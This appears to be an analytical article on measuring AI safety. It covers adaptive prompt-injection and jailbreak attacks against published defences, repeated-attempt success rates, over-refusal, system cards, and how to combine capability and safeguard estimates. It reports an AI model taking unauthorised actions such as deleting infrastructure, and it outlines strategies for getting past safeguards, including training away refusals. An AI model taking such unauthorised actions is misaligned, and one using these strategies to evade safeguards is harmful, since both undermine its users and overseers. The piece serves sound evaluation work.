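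$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\pi}\ H(\pi,a)\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\ \max_{a}\ H(\pi,a)$$

The left side is the harm when the designer knows the attack in advance, and the right side is the harm when the attacker knows the defence. In the example, the harm is 0 percent on the left and 100 percent on the right. In the standard robust problem, as on the right side, the attacker knows the defence.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For two defences on AgentDojo, attack success rose from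 as low as 1 percent with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95 percent with adapted ones. Participants in a red-teaming competition of more than 500 people also found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results are therefore evidence about the worst case, not predictions about ordinary use. They caution that the figures may not be comparable between defences, because they tested each one using the procedure from its original paper.

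Some developers now routinely test this way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates the adaptation of attacks to a defence and reports how one filter affects ordinary work. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o, completed 89.5 percent of AgentDojo tasks without an attack. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time even with no defence. A filter called PIGuard cut that to 0.0 percent, but it also cut task completion without an attack to 54.4 percent. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded in 8.2 percent of cases overall and 13.2 percent in banking, both higher than fixed attacks achieved with no filter.

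Whether the filter is worth having depends on how common attacks are. If 1 task in 100 comes under a fixed attack, the filter prevents at most one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, while the agent completes about 350 fewer of those tasks. Few operators would accept that unless a single harmful action could be catastrophic, and even then they would have to worry about the adapted attacks.

The wording of the user's task also affects how often attacks succeed. In the same benchmark, adapted attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the most decisions to the agent and 13.9 percent when the user specified everything. A developer who measured usefulness on open-ended tasks but safety on fully specified ones would miss how vulnerable the agent is on the open-ended tasks.

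Attackers can also try more than once. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measures this with Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts succeeds. VentureBeat reported success rates for repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

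If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 percent chance of success, about 95 percent of attackers would succeed within 15 tries. The actual success rate rises much more slowly, which suggests that the agent resists almost every time in some situations and is far easier to fool in others. Neither an average over all situations nor a score from the coding environment alone shows this difference.

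Giving the attacker many attempts is reasonable, because sending 200 emails is easy. But if the developer reports the worst of 200 attempts for harm and an average run for usefulness, the two scores again apply to different worlds. The operator also needs to know how much of the user's work the agent completes while the 200 attempts are coming in.

Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 could use other scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

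### The most harmful attack may leave the agent working

An attacker who wants the agent to send money needs it to keep working, so the most harmful attack against filter A is one that the filter fails to notice. Suppose that such an attack causes harm in 10 percent of runs, while the agent completes the user's task in 70 percent. An evaluator who measured both scores under this attack would report (70%, 10%) and miss that a cruder attack, which causes no harm, stops all work.

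Besides measuring both scores in the same run, the evaluator therefore has to search for an attack designed to reduce usefulness. Otherwise, "utility under attack" measures only how useful the agent remains under an attack designed for another purpose.

The published evidence on this is mixed. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several attacks on GPT-4o meant only to make it stop, and found that their usual attack, which pursues a harmful goal, disrupted the user's task at least as well. This gives some support to using one attack for both scores, but the agent they tested had no detector that aborts. The result may not hold with filter A, where a crude attack can stop everything.

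They also tested four attacks and counted a test case as lost if any of them succeeded. The usual attack alone left half of the user tasks incomplete. The figure rose to 68 percent when all four were counted, so in about 18 percent of cases the agent completed the task under the usual attack but failed under at least one of the others.

Those 18 points probably overstate the effect. Each of the other three attacks, used alone, left 31 to 33 percent of tasks incomplete, compared with 31 percent when there was no attack. Four runs give an unreliable agent four chances to fail by accident. A fair test would also run each task four times without an attack and count a task as failed if any run failed.

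Evaluators also shouldn't assume that an agent does no harm when nobody attacks it. The security company NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's own tests, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions without its users' authorisation, including deleting infrastructure, more often than GPT-5.5 did. An attack success rate leaves out such accidents because no attacker caused them.

### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

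Chatbots have a similar pair of scores: the share of harmful requests they answer, and the share of harmless requests they refuse, called over-refusal. Testers often use adversarial methods like jailbreaks with harmful requests, but measure over-refusal on ordinary requests or borderline ones, such as a parent's question about which household chemicals are poisonous.

The two scores can't come from the same run, because a request counts as either harmful or harmless. But the runs can share everything else, including the model version, the filter settings, the developer's instructions and the length of the conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its claude.ai app, the app's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A fair comparison would measure over-refusal with the same instructions in place.

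Suppose that a model behaves like this:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 6% | 2% |
| With safety instructions | 2% | 7% |

If one team tests harmful requests in the app and another tests harmless requests on the bare model, the developer will report 2 percent for both, although neither version achieves both results. Combining results from two policies this way makes the product look better than it is. Testing one policy under a separate worst-case world for each measure errs in the safer direction, by making the product look worse than it is.

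Usefulness can also be tested under adversarial pressure, and safety without it. A harmless question late in a suspicious conversation may trigger a refusal that the same question would not trigger on its own. A model may also answer a plainly worded harmful request, in which case an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

In developers' own tests, a model can improve on one score but do worse on the other. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

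### What the latest system cards report

Developers publish system cards, or model cards, to describe how they tested a new model. Recent cards cover most of these topics, but often in separate chapters. Anthropic's November card for its newest models covers safeguards and harmlessness in chapter 4 and prompt injection in section 5.2, an order Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on how much misuse the safeguards cover and another on how well they withstand attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) separates disallowed content from jailbreaks and prompt injection.

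Separate chapters are convenient for specialists, but they make it hard for a customer to combine the results, even if each chapter is sound. A low attack success rate in one chapter and a high task score in another don't show whether the agent finished its work while resisting the attack.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. The challenging requests in its safety tests came from real use and human red-teaming. Improvement on both measures is good evidence that the model isn't simply refusing more, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests during an attack.

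Google's model cards give some safety results only as changes from an earlier model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes unjustified refusals as low and compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro, using automated tests rather than red-teaming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* makes the same kind of comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Customers can see whether the new model is better, but they need an absolute figure for an older model to work out how often the new one fails. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for only one Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Argon.

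Even a complete set of scores must come from a single product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a task score from Mythos combined with a refusal score from Fable would not describe either product.

### One row for each world

The remedy is a table with a row for every world the developer tested and a column for every score. For the two filters it might look like this, with invented figures for the adapted attacks:

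| World | A: tasks completed | A: harm | B: tasks completed | B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Attack adapted to cause harm | 70% | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Attack adapted to stop work | 0% | 0% | 40% | 2% |

The headline "80% useful, 0% harm" now appears alongside the other rows. B completes 55 percent of tasks under the most harmful attack, and its harm rate is 2 percent under the attack that stops the most work.

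The table also shows that taking the worst cases separately can combine results that can't occur together. A's separate worst cases are 0 percent for tasks and 10 percent for harm, but an agent that has stopped working can't send anyone's money away. If one harmful action offsets 5 completed tasks, the separate worst cases give net scores of −50 for A and −20 for B, which makes B look better. When each row is scored on its own, A never falls below 0, while B falls to −5 under the attack adapted to cause harm, so A has the better worst case.

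Each row should also state the number of attempts, the tools and interface the agent used, which safeguards were active, and whether the tester designed the attack before or after seeing the defence. For refusals, the rows would cover ordinary requests, borderline requests and conversations under pressure, all tested with the same model and settings.

Much of this testing costs little. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 attacked test cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and the 97 tasks without an attack about $4. The attacked runs already provide scores for both usefulness and resistance, so measuring usefulness under attack costs nothing extra. Searching for adapted attacks is the expensive part, especially when it involves hundreds of people, and searching for attacks that stop the agent from working would add to the cost.

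## Combining the most capable model with the weakest safeguards in one risk estimate

A cautious tester of usefulness looks for the conditions in which an agent completes the fewest tasks. If the task is helping someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the worst case is a model that does the work well, so a cautious tester looks for the conditions in which it performs best. Poor prompts make a model look both less useful and less dangerous than it is. Underrating its usefulness loses the developer some sales, but underrating its danger could lead the developer to release it without adequate safeguards.

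Developers therefore measure dangerous capability and safeguards on different versions of the model. To measure capability, they use a version that does not refuse, often called "helpful-only", and try hard to get its best work by varying the prompts, providing tools and allowing plenty of time to reason. This is usually called elicitation. To measure the safeguards, red-teamers attack the version that customers will use and count how often they get past its refusals and filters.

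### Two attacks and two estimates

Suppose a model without refusals completes 60 percent of a set of harmful tasks. Red-teamers then find two attacks on the version with safeguards (all figures are invented):

| | Gets past the safeguards | Tasks completed once past | Harmful tasks completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Attack 2 | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |

A developer with separate teams could easily multiply the capability team's 60 percent by the red team's highest figure, 30 percent, and report a risk of 18 percent. But the more successful of the two attacks completes only 6 percent of the harmful tasks. The estimate is three times too high because attack 1 spoils most of the answers it obtains.

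Let *b*(*a*) be the share of requests for which attack *a* gets past the safeguards, *q*(*a*) the share of those that the model then completes, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the completion rate without refusals. As long as no attack has a *q*(*a*) above *q*<sub>0</sub>,

$$\max_a\ b(a)\,q(a)\ \le\ q_0\,\max_a\ b(a)$$

This is the same pessimism gap, but in a product instead of a sum. Also measuring the completion rate under the attack that most often gets past the safeguards puts a limit on the overstatement. Here that rate is 20 percent, not the 60 percent used in the estimate, so the 18 percent figure is at most three times too high.

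The condition on *q*<sub>0</sub> can fail, because safeguards may miss easy requests more often than hard ones. If an attack did no damage, and the 30 requests in 100 that got past the safeguards were all among the 60 that the model can handle, the attacker would complete 30 tasks instead of 18.

Task difficulty matters in real tests too. According to SC Media, automated attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for Opus 4.8. But most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. Multiplying 5.4 percent by a capability score from hard tasks would give a figure that describes neither the simple tasks nor the hard ones.

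### How developers and governments combine the two

Developers mostly use the two measurements in sequence. The first step is to assess the model's capabilities without safeguards, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its capability levels for models without additional mitigations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the next step using safety cases, structured arguments that a risk is low enough. If the model cannot do the harmful task, the developer can argue that this inability keeps the risk low. If it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards do so and test them by red-teaming.

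In the two-attack example, the 60 percent score would rule out the argument from inability, so the rest of the case would concern the safeguards. That would be equally true for a model that completes 95 percent of the tasks, although the same safeguard failure would do more harm with the stronger model.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical in cybersecurity, and the company still released it widely. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The rating describes what the model can do, but the decision to release it depended on the safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released product is limited to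 defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and that it is blocked from creating exploits for now.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to a single estimate. It requires the company to publish regular reports that assess the risk remaining from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It includes no formula for combining capability and safeguard failure.

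In an earlier document on its safeguards, Anthropic was most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information on most questions in a field. To meet this standard, a single attack has to get good answers and get them on most questions. Neither attack in the example would meet it, since one usually gets poor answers and the other rarely gets any.

A draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity also judges one attack at a time. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four points:

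- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

The first score falls if an expert has to pick the few good outputs from many bad ones. If that score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the evaluator adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last, so adding scores works roughly like multiplying risks. Evaluators can raise this level but not lower it.

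Some system cards report on both capability and safeguards for the same threat. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was far from able to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version still refused. Both results are reassuring, so how they are combined hardly matters. It matters much more for Mythos 5, because Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

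*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes five principles as a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. A later proposal by researchers from the institute and elsewhere, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), connects such tests to an estimate of harm. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then feeds the estimate into a model of how many people that effort would deter, and updates it after release.

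Measuring the effort needed to evade safeguards can reveal differences that don't show up in a pass rate. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a model, and that 40 of them would spend at least a day trying, including 2 who would spend two months. A safeguard that takes a day to evade would deter 60 people and one that takes two months would deter 98, although a red team with enough time would get past both.

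The United States has its own draft guidance, which NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes as voluntary best practices.

### How much ability an attack costs

The gap between 18 and 6 percent depends on how badly attacks damage the model's answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence of this damage in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to repeat a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43 percent on GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Earlier studies had often counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse.

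Two experiments with 37 jailbreaks separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability. The first put harmful requests to a model whose safety training had already been removed. The second put ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality the most. Attacks 1 and 2 follow the same pattern.

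Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then attacked those refusals. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the questions that the model answers:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{q_0 - q(a)}{q_0}$$

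The tax is 67 percent for invented attack 1 and 8 percent for invented attack 2. Among the eight real attacks, it ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers relied on the model's own safety training, some attacks got past that training more than 99 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26 percent.

Two findings weaken the idea that the damage attacks do to a model's answers protects the public. Attacks that got past refusals at similar rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so an attacker does not always have to give up quality to get past more often. Some methods, including further training to undo the refusals, reduced accuracy only slightly.

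The 2025 study also found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger models about as much as that of smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among newer models, the more capable ones lost less. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten styles of prompt and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost only 7.7 percent. The two studies' results may differ because of the newer models, the prompts or the choice of attacks, since many of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers.

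On the three models with Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate filters that watch for dangerous exchanges, the strongest attack evaded the filter 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Making the attack better at evading the filter did not increase this loss. With the lowest evasion rate and a 5 percent loss of accuracy, an attacker keeps 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87 percent, of what the model can do without safeguards. Multiplying the separate worst cases would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of at most 1.14, compared with 3 in the example.

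This calculation has weak points. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on only 25 harmful requests, and they measured accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. They counted a request as evading the filter if the filter did not block the exchange, but the model itself might still refuse. The loss in accuracy was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models and attacks, it averaged 21.8 percent on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the set that needed the least.

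In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the attacks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. If the strongest attack reduced performance on that task as much, multiplying the separate worst cases could overstate the risk by a factor of about 1.8. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This seems right for question answering, but the size of the performance loss on long tasks is still uncertain.

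### Reasons to keep the higher figure

The worst single attack is only the worst one found so far. Suppose that a month after release someone finds attack 3, which gets past the safeguards 30 percent of the time and leaves 58 percent task success. The figure for the worst single attack jumps from 6 to 17.4 percent, while the separate figure stays at 18. A developer who had approved the release based on the 6 percent figure would have to reconsider it. But the separate figure can still be too low if a new attack gets past the safeguards more often. If an attack did so 90 percent of the time with the same task success, the risk would be 52 percent.

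Attackers can also try again. If attempts with attack 2 are independent, four attempts get past the safeguards at least once 34 percent of the time and complete about 19 percent of the tasks, which is already more than 18 percent. Real attempts are less independent, as the repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 showed, but the success rate for one attempt can still be far below the rate for an attacker who keeps trying.

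An attacker can also choose a different attack for each task. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 out of 1 on each of three models, but choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the score to between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of this gain may be luck, because picking the highest of 37 scores favours generous grades. A real attacker also might not recognise the best answer. The set of worlds should still include these mixed strategies, since the independent choices that a rectangular set allows are realistic here.

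Taking the worst case for each factor separately may also combine two kinds of attacker. Suppose access to the model would raise a novice's chance of completing a harmful project by 40 percentage points, but a novice gets past the safeguards only 1 percent of the time. An expert gets past them 30 percent of the time but gains only 5 points. Multiplying the novice's 40 points by the expert's 30 percent gives an added risk of 12 points, although the added risk is 0.4 points for the novice and 1.5 for the expert. If the expert then publishes an attack that anyone can use, the novice's added risk does rise to 12 points.

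The strongest reason to be pessimistic applies when attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, which Nikolić and colleagues found need not reduce its accuracy much. In the example, the pass rate becomes 100 percent and task success stays near 60 percent, so the risk is about 60 percent. The same world is now worst for both capability and safeguards, so the gap is zero, and even 18 percent is much too low. Attackers certainly have access to the weights if the developer publishes them. Otherwise, the likelihood of this world depends on security, which is why Anthropic asks for arguments that cover stolen weights as well as use of the product.

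Safeguards can also be missing by mistake. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model's training to refuse was a separate protection, but a red-team test of the public product would have missed the gap.

Evidence from actual misuse is more reassuring so far. The cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic (2026) described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). But the company can describe only the misuse it detected, and Fable was available for only part of that period.

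A developer who wants a margin for all this should choose its size deliberately. In the example, combining separate worst cases gives a threefold margin only because attack 1 spoils so many answers. Against the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, the same method would add at most 14 percent, so the margin would be smallest against the most effective attack. The developer could instead triple the risk estimate for the worst single attack, cap it at the risk without any safeguards, and state that it did so.

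### Weak for benefits, strong for harms

A release decision also has to weigh the model's benefits, which often depend on the same abilities as its harms. Suppose a developer does not know how good a model is at biology. The table gives the benefit of releasing the model and the harm that remains after safeguards, in the same units.

| | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is weak at biology | 10 | 2 | 8 |
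| The model is strong at biology | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A committee that combines the lowest benefit with the highest harm gets 10 − 20 = −10 and blocks the release, although releasing the model does more good than harm in both cases. The committee has counted its uncertainty about the model's capability twice, by assuming the model is weak when estimating benefit and strong when estimating harm. A model too weak to help a researcher plan an experiment is probably also too weak to help an attacker plan one.

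A developer can just as easily make the opposite mistake by combining the benefits of a strong model with the harms of a weak one. This gives 40 − 2 = 38, far more than the release could achieve in either case. This mistake could happen without any intent to mislead if the product team assumes the model is good at biology and the safety team finds no proof that it is.

Blocking the release can still be right if the law or the developer's own policy forbids harm above 15 regardless of the benefits, because the strong case exceeds that limit. The two worst figures can also occur together if they depend on different things. For example, benefits might be low because hospitals are slow to adopt the model, while harms are high because someone has published a new jailbreak. Slow adoption would not prevent the jailbreak, so a committee can reasonably consider both at once.

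Safeguards can leave legitimate users with a weaker model than attackers get. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, they pass the request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An attacker who evades the classifiers still gets Fable 5's full capabilities. In this case, it is accurate to judge the benefits to security engineers by Opus 4.8 and the harms by Fable 5, as long as the estimate of harm also accounts for how rarely attackers evade the classifiers.

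Developers also sometimes assume high capability before they have proved it. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* similarly stated that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. Developers use this assumption as a deliberate margin of safety when deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and they can relax the safeguards if later tests show that the model is weaker. This would become double counting only if the developer then used the low estimate of capability to value the benefits.

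An estimate that credits classifiers with preventing harm should also count the help users lose when those classifiers catch harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it made this margin wider than for earlier models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut the number of times Fable 5 switched to a weaker model on biology requests by about 85 percent. Many of the eliminated switches had affected people with everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result.

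Benefits and harms also need the same baseline. Some developers defend a release by citing its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 40 and a harm of 20, but rival models would bring 30 of that benefit and 15 of that harm anyway. The net benefit is 40 − 20 = 20 compared with a world without such models, or 10 − 5 = 5 compared with a world that has only the rival models. Subtracting the marginal harm from the full benefit gives 35, which is wrong for both baselines. If a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic requires an analysis of competitors and of the benefits, and approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

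The comparison can change while the model stays the same. To illustrate its jailbreak scale, Anthropic imagines a model that can find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that released this ability just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. A defender with a scanner gains nothing from the ability either, so an evaluator who stops counting it as a harm should also stop counting it as a benefit.
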